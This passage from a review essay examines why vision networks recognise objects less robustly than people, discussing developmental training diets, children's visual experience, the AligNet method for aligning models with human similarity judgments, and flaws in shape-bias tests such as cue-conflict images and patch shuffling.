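where σ is the width of the blur in pixels, w is the width of the image and x is acuity as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20, which is barely noticeable.

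For contrast, the program breaks the image into wave patterns, from broad gradations of light down to fine ripples, and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

T = β × P × (1 − C)

P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. If β is 0.0002 and sensitivity is half its adult level, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. Past a certain age, it also divides this threshold by a number that grows with each month. For colour, the program mixes a grey copy of the image with the original, and the share of the original rises to 100% as colour vision matures.

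The researchers trained three main versions, all for 300 passes. In DVD-S each pass stands for one month of life, so the network reaches 25 only at the end. DVD-B ages two months per pass and DVD-P four. The main training set was ecoset, with 1.5 million photographs in 565 basic-level categories:

| Training of ResNet-50 on ecoset | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 63.0% |
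| DVD-P | 70% | 65.0% |
| DVD-B | 83% | 4.3 points below ordinary training |

DVD-S reached 90%. The pattern was similar on ImageNet and on a smaller set of 280,000 photographs, and DVD-B raised shape bias in all eight of the other architectures that Lu and colleagues tried, including two vision transformers. The team had chosen the three versions partly for their shape bias on the smaller set, so the high scores there are unsurprising, but they used the same settings elsewhere without further tuning.

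The diet also made networks more robust to degraded images. In tests of 16 kinds of degradation, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under severe noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with severe quality defects such as heavy compression. The blur result is less impressive than the others because the diet included blurred images but not noise, rain or snow.

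IllusionBench helps test whether these networks use whole shapes or only pieces of outline. Its images are scenes whose contents form a hidden shape, such as a cat in a bank of clouds. DVD-S named the shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted photographs, though it still missed most of the shapes. Chat models did worse than DVD-S (21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15.2% for GPT-4o), but the published prompt asked only for an ImageNet label, so naming the scene was a reasonable answer.

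Contrast turned out to be the most important part of the diet, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. When the researchers trained networks on parts of the diet, contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, acuity alone 41%, and acuity and colour together 44%, compared with 85% for all three. Contrast also improved robustness the most. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong patterns in an image mostly carry its large forms and the weak ones mostly carry its textures, so deleting the weak ones leaves the network little except form to learn from. Each of these figures comes from a single trained network, but the gap between 73% and 41% is large.

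To test whether the order matters, they also trained networks with the ages shuffled, so that the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour came in random order. Shape bias was markedly lower than with the natural order, especially in the middle and later stages of training, so the diet does more than add variety to the images. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* supports this. It examined the origin of two types of cell in the visual system, and also found that training in a developmental order made a network's processing more global and shape-based.

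### Practice with noisy pictures

If robustness comes from experience, adults should be able to acquire more of it. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, had people practise recognising objects in heavy visual noise. In each practice trial, a picture slowly emerged from the noise until the participant stopped it and chose one of 16 categories, eight animal and eight inanimate, such as teapots and jeeps. The participant then painted over the parts of the picture that had helped them recognise the object. Before and after practice, the researchers measured what proportion of the signal had to come from the object rather than noise for participants to recognise pictures they hadn't seen before.

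Twenty people got better at recognising objects in noisy pictures after practising on 800 of them from all 16 categories. Six CNNs trained on clear ImageNet photographs did much worse than the people at first, but after training on the same 800 pictures they did about as well as the people did after practice.

In the more informative experiment, sixteen people practised only on animals and another sixteen only on inanimate things. All sixteen people in the animal group became better at recognising animals in noise, but the group showed no reliable gain on inanimate things. The other group improved on inanimate things but not reliably on animals, although the difference between its two results was not statistically significant. People had apparently learned how lions or teapots look in noise, rather than how to ignore noise in general.

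At first, unlike people, CNNs trained on noisy images of animals also got better at recognizing inanimate objects, though they improved more on animals. Jang and Tong suspected that adults had already learned the general part of this skill from years of seeing in rain, snow and poor light, so they gave the CNNs preliminary training with mild noise until the networks matched people's starting level. Further training on one group of categories then improved recognition of that group only, as it had in people. In VGG-19, one of the six networks, the general gains arose in the early layers and the category-specific gains in the late layers.

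This makes it plausible that people's general tolerance of noise comes from experience, but it does not rule out an evolved, innate tolerance. Adults born with that tolerance would also begin the experiment with no need to learn it.

### Children and the number of images

The main objection to this view is that children become robust after seeing far fewer images than large models need. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, showing each picture for 300 milliseconds. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white, and others had small parts of the image displaced. Even the 4- to 6-year-olds did better on these than CNNs trained on ImageNet. They also made more mistakes than adults on undistorted pictures, largely because they struggled with certain categories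 (they recognised 36% of clocks, compared with 97% for adults). Relative to their accuracy on undistorted pictures, they lost only slightly more accuracy from distortion than adults did. The 4- to 6-year-olds already had a shape bias of 88%.

The number of images a child has seen depends on what counts as a new image. Huber and colleagues estimate that the youngest group makes about 2.6 fixations a second, where a fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one spot. A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds in total. Counting every fixation as a new image gives about 200 million images. Counting one new image a minute, on the grounds that the view in daily life changes slowly, gives 1.3 million, about the size of ImageNet.

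The images a model has seen are equally hard to count, because models go through the same images many times. SWAG, a CNN trained on 3.6 billion images, was about as robust as the 13- to 15-year-olds after 7.2 billion presentations. Those teenagers had seen about 779 million images, even with every fixation counted. The gap is smaller for BiT-M, a CNN trained on 14 million images. If repeated images are not counted for the model, and a child sees a new image about every eight seconds, a five-year-old would have seen about ten million images, not far below BiT-M's total. But by most ways of counting, the children had seen fewer images than the models. The experiment may have favoured the children, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had named correctly in earlier studies.

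Later work suggests the same. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (July 2025), Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues found that children as young as three could identify objects shown for a tenth of a second between visual masks. According to Temple University (2025), the only models that did better than the 3- to 5-year-olds had more visual experience than a human could ever have. Toddlers in Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures.

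Some of the groundwork is in place even earlier. Henry, in *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*, reports that researchers scanned the brains of 130 two-month-old babies and could tell from the activity which of 12 categories a baby was looking at. This shows that the babies' brains respond differently to different kinds of picture, which is a much weaker ability than recognising a cat in fog, but the babies had had very little training, with only two months of poor eyesight.

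Defenders of the training-image view reply that counting images ignores how children see objects. A toddler who walks round a chair sees it from dozens of angles in one unbroken sequence lasting a few seconds, and can touch it, whereas ImageNet has about a thousand unrelated photographs of different chairs. Huber and colleagues themselves suggest that children may need so little input because it is continuous, first-person and comes from several senses. They also list built-in assumptions about the world and the replay of memories during sleep as possible reasons.

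The reply has some experimental support. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on the views an agent gets by moving through its surroundings, and the models went from relying on colour to relying on shape. By varying the training, the researchers traced the change to seeing many views of the same object. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of input with the progression of infant vision, training networks without labels on continuous videos of objects that go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. They conclude that this progression helps to explain how robust vision arises.

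But even with better-structured input, networks still need more visual experience than children do. Huber and colleagues cite an estimate that models learning from natural video would need millions of years of it to match people at recognising objects. The developmental visual diet doesn't close the gap either. It uses 300 passes through 1.5 million photographs, or 450 million presentations, which is more than twice the highest estimate of a five-year-old's fixations, and the photographs are still separate snapshots. A direct test of the reply would give an existing architecture roughly the amount and kind of experience a child has had by five, then test both on the same distorted pictures.

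## The view that models lack human category structure

Another explanation is that networks learn to tell categories apart but not how people relate them, and that this contributes to their failures when pictures change. People group dogs with fish and lizards as animals, and with oak trees as living things, but not with trucks. The explanations based on network design and training images concern the features a network extracts from a picture, but a network could extract good features and still relate its categories quite differently from people.

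Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, make the fullest case that models lack human category structure. In the study, led from Google DeepMind, they treat the list of numbers a network computes for an image as a position in a space, so images with similar lists lie close together. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, images of lizards lay close to images of some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The researchers argue that models capture relations between closely related kinds, such as breeds of dog, much better than broad relations, such as what dogs share with fish.

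Ordinary training does little to teach a network the broad relations between categories, because the usual penalty depends only on the probability of the correct label. If a network gives "Dalmatian" a probability of 30% for a photograph of a Dalmatian, the penalty is the same whether the other 70% goes to other dogs or to fire engines. The network may still represent kinds that look alike as similar, but dogs and fish don't look alike, even though both are animals. Training with language does not fully solve the problem, since *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) reports that vision-language models often name a species correctly but get its broader category wrong.

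### How a network could abstract a category from examples

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), asks how a network that learns only from particular pictures can form a general category at all. This question comes before the question of how categories relate, and Buckner approaches it through a puzzle from John Locke. Every triangle a person has seen had particular sides and angles, but the general idea of a triangle has to cover them all. Locke wrote that it must be equilateral, scalene and so on, "all and none of these at once".

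George Berkeley ridiculed the suggestion that anyone could form such a contradictory idea. He and David Hume proposed that people instead think of particular triangles and let these stand for the rest. But then the mind needs a way to choose suitable examples, and Hume attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

Buckner solves this by treating the general idea as a region of a space rather than as a picture. A cat seen from the front may be more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind, if only their pixels are compared. The positions of cats and dogs in pixel space are therefore tangled together, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball (a comparison Buckner takes from neuroscience). Recognition requires untangling these positions until a simple boundary can separate cats from dogs.

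A convolutional network forms abstract categories in small steps, a process Buckner calls transformational abstraction. Pooling discards the exact position where a filter detected its feature, so each round of filtering and pooling makes the network tolerate a little more variation in size, position and pose. Eventually all triangles occupy one region of the network's representation space, with equilateral and scalene ones at different points in it, and the region itself is not a picture of any triangle.

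Buckner also uses this idea to answer Hume's problem. If a network can turn pictures into points in a region, a related network can turn points back into pictures. He cites one that generates pictures of chairs in many designs and poses, including designs intermediate between two given chairs. Reversing the process requires extra machinery because pooling discards some of the information needed to rebuild the image.

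Kayyam blames the same operation, pooling, for the loss of shape. Both claims can be true, because ignoring small shifts in an edge helps a network cope with a change of pose, while ignoring larger shifts discards the arrangement of parts. A region that also includes scrambled silhouettes is too broad to represent the general idea of the object. Not all networks become steadily more human-like from layer to layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the closest match to people in the last layer of every CNN tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images with text.

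Buckner's account explains how varied chairs can end up in one region, but not why that region should be closer to the one for tables than to the one for dogs. A network could separate a thousand categories perfectly with their regions in almost any arrangement. It could also form a region for "animal", but something would have to cause this, such as training on superordinate labels. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) supports the idea that broad training goals can help. Buckner claims to explain only one component of intelligence, so this is a gap in the account rather than an error.

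### Odd-one-out judgments

Researchers compare how people and models arrange categories by showing three pictures and asking which is least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

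The researchers compute a model's choice from the list of numbers it produces for each picture, so the model doesn't need to understand the question. For each pair of pictures, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products to get a similarity score. The picture outside the highest-scoring pair is the odd one out. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time.

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of these judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Each person judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet. The researchers sampled from 717 broader groups of ImageNet categories so that dog breeds would not dominate. Human agreement in this table is how often one person's answer matched the majority answer of the others:

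| Type of triplet | The three pictures | Human agreement | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | Three different categories | 61.9% | 3.25 seconds |
| Fine-grained | All from one category | 65.9% | 3.07 seconds |
| Class-boundary | Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 2.04 seconds |

The coarse-grained triplets often have no clearly correct answer, and the instructions allowed people to judge by meaning or appearance. The test therefore measures agreement with people's usual sense of similarity, which is not quite the same as knowing which categories belong to which broader ones.

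### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to give models the missing structure. Their method, AligNet, starts from THINGS, an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 people. THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of object but has only one photograph of each. According to Lampinen and Greff, powerful models trained directly on so few photographs quickly overfit and lose many of their earlier skills.

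The researchers therefore used the judgments to adjust a single model, the teacher. They chose SigLIP-So400m, a large vision transformer trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. They left the network itself unchanged and fitted a linear transformation of its output,

x′ = Wx + b

where x is the list of numbers for an image, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. They fitted W and b to reproduce how divided people were likely to be over each triplet, as well as which picture they chose. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, to preserve the fine distinctions that the model already made. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%.

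To produce far more judgments than people could supply, the researchers ran about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted the results into 500 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average. They call these clusters superordinate, but ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so each cluster holds only about two categories' worth of photographs on average, and a typical cluster is much narrower than "animal". They then drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.

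For each triplet, the teacher's three similarity scores become probabilities through the softmax formula:

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

S_ab is the similarity of pictures a and b, and p(a, b) is the probability that they belong together and c is the odd one out. Suppose the teacher gives these scores to the fox, the cat and the starfish:

| Pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Probability | Odd one out |
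|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 63% | Starfish |
| Fox and starfish | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23% | Cat |
| Cat and starfish | 0.5 | 1.65 | 14% | Fox |

The three exponentials add up to 11.76, and 7.39 / 11.76 is 0.63. The probabilities are more informative than the answer "starfish" alone because they also show that the cat is a more plausible alternative than the fox.

In the last step, distillation, other models learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a student model has the first two scores the other way round, perhaps because the fox and the starfish have similar backgrounds. It then gives the starfish a probability of 23% and the cat 63%. The training penalty is

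Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each answer, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three answers. Here it comes to 0.63 × 1 − 0.23 × 1 + 0 = 0.40, and it would fall to zero if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this penalty over millions of triplets, while a second penalty discourages large departures from the original weights. (In practice the researchers also divided the student's scores by 100 before applying the softmax.)

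### Agreement with people before and after

The main tests used seven students, all vision transformers with different original training. On coarse-grained triplets, they agreed with the majority of people 35–57% of the time before AligNet and 66–69% afterwards. Two large ImageNet classifiers started barely above chance.

The later scores exceed the human figure of 61.9%, which means that the models' answers were closer to the majority's than one person's answers typically are, not that the models judge similarity better than people do. A majority is easier to predict than an individual because individual quirks partly cancel out.

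After alignment, the models also tended to be more uncertain about triplets that took people longer to judge. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was 0.48 to 0.51, compared with −0.01 to 0.18 before alignment. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later compared nine aligned models with their originals and also found that alignment helped them match people's triplet choices, raising accuracy from 48.0% to 57.9%. The aligned models were also slightly better at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects.

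The Levels results give weaker support to the claim that models are good at fine distinctions and poor at broad ones. Before alignment, the seven students were on average 17 points below human agreement on coarse-grained triplets and 14 points below it on fine-grained ones. Most of them did well on the class-boundary task, where six of the seven scored between 82% and 94%. Alignment helped less on fine-grained triplets, where the range of scores went from 41–63% to 59–63%. Since these triplets show three pictures of one category, they do not test whether a model relates one dog breed properly to another.

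General chat models did better than most of the unaligned students. The supplement to the preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives scores for two of Google's models. On coarse-grained triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 61.3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55.0%, both below every aligned student. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a percentage point of human agreement without any training on AligNet, at the level where models were supposed to lack human category structure. It also scored 61.3% on fine-grained triplets, higher than five of the seven aligned students.

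Training on everyday categories was not enough to produce human-like judgments. The supplement compares four CNN designs trained on ImageNet with the same designs trained on ecoset, which has basic-level categories. The ecoset versions did better on coarse-grained triplets in three of the four cases, but none scored above 46%.

AligNet simplifies human similarity judgments by giving each photograph a fixed position, regardless of which two photographs it is compared with, whereas people's judgments can depend on the comparison. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this limitation. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity judgments may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgments contain flaws a useful system might do better to avoid.

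### Effects on recognition

Better agreement on odd-one-out judgments would matter little for robustness if recognition stayed the same, so the researchers also tested recognition, starting with learning from a single example. They froze each model's weights and trained a linear classifier on one labelled photograph per category. Across ten image collections, including birds, flowers and scenes, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. Among the largest gains was that of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, which reached 2.7 times its original accuracy on pet breeds.

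BREEDS comes closer to testing knowledge of broader categories. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then apply it to poodles and German shepherds. Aligned models did better on all four BREEDS collections, whatever their original training, and the weakest models gained the most. But BREEDS uses ImageNet categories, and AligNet draws its triplets from the whole ImageNet training set, so the network beneath the classifier may already have seen poodles even though the classifier was not trained on them.

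A vision transformer trained from scratch on AligNet alone did about as well as the other aligned students on two of the BREEDS collections and slightly worse on the other two. It did much worse at learning from single examples, with about 27% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 56% for an aligned SigLIP of the same size. The teacher's similarity judgments seem nearly sufficient for grouping unfamiliar breeds, but they don't replace what else a model learns from ordinary training.

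On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, alignment raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. Even so, an aligned ViT-B originally trained on ImageNet labels classified only 15.2% of the photographs correctly.

Gains were smaller on damaged images and artistic versions of objects. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions. The SigLIP models became slightly worse at both. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that AligNet makes concepts clearer but does not help when damage or artistic style causes the mistake. This fits the idea behind the method, because category information, such as that a cat is an animal, helps a model group new examples but does little to help it recover a blurred outline.

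### Human structure or a strong teacher

AligNet gives student models a more human-like arrangement of categories, but it also lets them copy a powerful model trained on a huge collection of images and text. Copying such a model could improve recognition even if human judgments contributed nothing.

The supplement separates the two by repeating the procedure with the original SigLIP-So400m as teacher, without the adjustment to human judgments. It also reports what happens when the linear transformation is fitted directly to each student, with no teacher and no change to the network. The table gives agreement with people on coarse-grained triplets:

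| Model | Original training | Unchanged | Unadjusted teacher | Full AligNet | Linear transformation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 40% | 59% | 67% | 46% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36% | 56% | 68% | 41% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35% | 58% | 69% | 42% |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet without labels | 52% | 56% | 66% | 58% |
| DINOv2 | Larger collection without labels | 57% | 49% | 69% | 66% |
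| CapPa | Writing captions | 43% | 54% | 66% | 67% |
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 47% | 52% | 68% | 68% |

Average agreement rises from 44% to 55% with the unadjusted teacher and to 67% with the adjusted one, so the human judgments account for slightly more than half of the improvement. The human judgments also changed which pictures of the same category lay close together. The researchers picked 200 pairs on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most and asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents were, ignoring superficial appearance. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version trained on human judgments and at −0.12 with the other.

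When learning from single examples, by contrast, students of the unadjusted teacher gained nearly as much accuracy as students of the adjusted one. The small advantage from using human judgments was statistically reliable, but Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the teacher model and the distillation method. Random triplets gave much worse results than triplets drawn from the human-adjusted clusters. Drawing triplets by ImageNet label worked as well as using the clusters, so the clusters were not essential either.

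This comparison covers similarity judgments and learning from single examples, but not BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it does not show how much the human judgments contributed to the gains in robustness. There is some indirect evidence that they helped. The teacher improved on BREEDS after training on AligNet, which it could not have done by copying a stronger model, and some students outperformed it on one of the four collections. The researchers take the students' results as suggestive evidence that the human judgments helped. But the teacher was originally trained on a different collection, so additional training on ImageNet photographs could also explain its improvement. Testing students of the unadjusted teacher on BREEDS and ImageNet-A would show how much the human judgments contributed.

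Robustness can also improve without human-like categories. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 leading ImageNet classifiers built to resist adversarial changes. The models agreed with people on 61% to 73% of judgments, compared with a human ceiling of 86% to 88%. Because they are robust to only one unusual kind of change, the result does not rule out a link between category structure and robustness to more ordinary changes.

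The last column of the table shows agreement after a linear transformation, which can only reweight and combine numbers that a network already computes. The transformation raised agreement to between 66% and 68% in SigLIP, CapPa and DINOv2, about as high as full AligNet. These models already held most of the information needed to judge broad similarity as people do, but gave it too little weight, much as AlexNet represented shape without making full use of it. The three networks trained on ImageNet labels reached only 41% to 46%, so the claim that models lack human category structure fits them much better than it fits models trained on larger and more varied collections.

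## The view that tests exaggerate the difference

Some researchers think the usual tests make the gap look larger than it is, which would leave less of it for network design, training images and category structure to explain. A difference in viewing conditions, permitted answers or scoring rules can lower a score without lowering the ability to recognise objects.

Developmental psychologists have long faced the problem that infants may fail a test for reasons other than ignorance. A baby who drops a toy may seem not to know that things fall, but may just have poor control of its hands. In experiments that require no handling, infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. In the 2020 *PNAS* article *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone calls what a creature knows its competence and what it does in a particular test its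 performance. He argues that researchers should separate the two for machines as well.

One example is patterns that look meaningless to people but that ImageNet networks confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A network has to pick one of its 1,000 labels, whereas a person can say "grey bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from ImageNet labels too, participants picked the network's label more often than chance. The agreement was modest, but it makes the network's answers look less bizarre.

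Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, turn this kind of caution into a checklist:

- Isolate the property under study, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Make the conditions as similar as possible, and state any differences that remain.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires.
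- Test whether the result holds for other tasks and images.
- Resist interpreting a network's behaviour as if it were a person's.

Funke's team uses an experiment on cropped photographs to show how unequal conditions can exaggerate the difference between people and networks. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues shrank and blurred crops step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.14 for computer programs given the same crops. Ullman's group concluded that people use features that the programs lack. But the crops came from a search for the point where human recognition fails, so people were bound to show a drop. When Funke's team ran a similar search with BagNet-33, which classifies images using only squares 33 pixels wide, the drop on the network's own crops was 0.99.

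The 0.14 and the 0.99 are not strictly comparable, because the 0.99 is a drop in one network's probability for the right category, and the 2016 study used other programs. The result still undermines the claim that only people show a sudden drop, but it does not show that people and networks need the same details, since they failed on different crops.

Firestone also described one difference that he thought had held up under fair testing. Nine CNNs had done little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that gives people and networks the same two possible answers. Funke and colleagues point out that those networks had at most six layers. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet learned the same-different tasks well from 28,000 images, while the earlier study had used a million. With only 1,000 images, it did worse on them than on tasks about position, but people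 come to such tasks with a lifetime of visual experience.

Careless tests can also hide a difference. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, compared with 88% for people. That score is weak evidence of contour integration, because the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour, while people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. BagNet-33, which processes small squares of the image separately, reached nearly 90% on the original task, probably by detecting the loose end of a short line.

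### Faults in the cue-conflict images

The best-known evidence of a gap comes from the cue-conflict test, in which people usually classified images by shape and ImageNet-trained CNNs more often by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues find three faults in the test.

Some of the textures contain recognisable shapes. One image combines the shape of a boat with a "texture" taken from chairs, in which pieces of chair are still visible. A network that classifies this image as a chair may therefore be recognising the shape of a chair leg.

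The texture also covers the background, so it takes up a larger area than the shape. When Wolff and Wolff blanked out the background, ResNet-50's shape bias roughly tripled.

The remaining fault affects the human scores. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so anyone unsure what to choose could match the outline in the picture to the outline on an icon. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test that way, so the size of this effect is unclear.

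The human score may also be high partly because people could not tell what the textures were and so answered by shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Difficulty identifying textures would also explain why people in the original study still leaned towards shape when the researchers told them to click on the texture.

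### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Shape bias is a share of the shape and texture answers only, so it does not show how often a network recognises either cue. Suppose two networks each see 1,000 images:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 200 | 300 | 500 | 0.4 |
| Network B | 40 | 60 | 900 | 0.4 |

Network A recognises each cue five times as often, but the scores are identical. If A got worse at textures and gave only 100 texture answers, its shape bias would rise to 0.67 even though it gave no more shape answers than before.

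A network's shape bias can rise even as it gets worse at recognizing shapes. Kim and colleagues compressed several ResNets by reducing the precision of their stored numbers from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose as accuracy on ImageNet fell. When the researchers measured shape and texture recognition separately on their own images, the networks were getting worse at both.

They also object to restricting a network's answers to the categories in the test. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for a cat with a dog's texture, removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a shape answer. With restricted answers, ImageNet-trained CNNs gave the correct shape for 20% of the cue-conflict images and the correct texture for 30%. With every label allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Those averages give shape biases of 0.40 and 0.16 respectively,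 so allowing every label makes the networks look less like people. It also makes the test conditions less equal, since people chose from only sixteen answers.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten are categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten are categories that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image shows one cue as cleanly as possible. A network ranks all its labels, and the score for each cue is

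sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r

where N is the number of images and r is the rank of the correct label. A correct label in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2 and in hundredth place 1/100. Kim and colleagues report the two sensitivities separately, along with a preference score, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both.

People agreed much more about these images (0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture), and CNNs named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures when every label was allowed. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But this near-even score depends on the choice of categories, because the shape score comes from clocks and the texture score from strawberries. The images also contain no conflict, so they show how well a network can use each cue alone, not which cue it follows when the two disagree. Part of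 the case for the new test is also circular, because the researchers count it in the test's favour that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raise the shape preference it measures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used cue suppression, which weakens one kind of information without setting it against another, and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 800 ImageNet photographs in sixteen categories. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths fur while keeping strong edges. They suppressed global shape by cutting each picture into a three by three grid of pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffling them. They suppressed local shape in the same way, using a six by six grid with pieces about 37 pixels wide.

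Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, never the same photograph twice. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
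| ConvNeXtV2 (a modern CNN) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% after the finer shuffle, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. People also lose the most accuracy from the finer shuffle, but much less than the model does. The other ResNet-50 has the same design but keeps 62% after that shuffle, so the improvement came from training. Some of it may be practice for the test, because modern training often alters pictures in similar ways, such as by blanking out squares.

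The scoring rule also affects how large the gap looks. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people only had to click on the right name and could guess instead of clicking "not clear". When the researchers accepted each network's most probable answer, ConvNeXtV2's score after the finer shuffle rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, less than two points below people's. The standard ResNet-50's score rose only from 27.6% to 36.1%. The rule therefore accounts for most of the gap for the modern ConvNeXtV2 and about a sixth of it for the older ResNet-50.

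The choice of photographs may have favoured the networks, because most of them were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

### Whether shuffling isolates shape

Kayyam, who argues that CNNs favour texture by design, replies that suppression removes neither cue completely, so what remains can mislead. He accepts that the textured background of the cue-conflict images is a fault, but reports that both methods showed a preference for texture in his own experiment with small figures.

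Burgert and colleagues' own measurements give his objection some support. They found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Comparing 80% with 28% may therefore mean comparing a mild loss of texture with a severe loss of shape.

The shuffle has other problems. When the pieces are 75 pixels wide, a dog's head or a small object can fit inside one piece and stay intact. The cuts also add straight edges that were not in the photograph. The researchers capped the texture measures at 100%, so those measures could not detect any increase caused by the added edges.

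A network's high score after shuffling shows that it can do without the arrangement of parts in these photographs. The more basic limit of the test is that it does not show whether the network could use that arrangement if it had to. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the coarse shuffle because the remaining parts were enough to name the object, but this does not mean that they make little use of global shape.

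Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to make the two kinds of damage comparable. They replace shuffling with a distortion that bends the picture smoothly, and suppress texture with ordinary blur. For each setting they calculate

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, based on simple measurements of the images that involve none of the networks under test. If blurring cuts J from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture after all.

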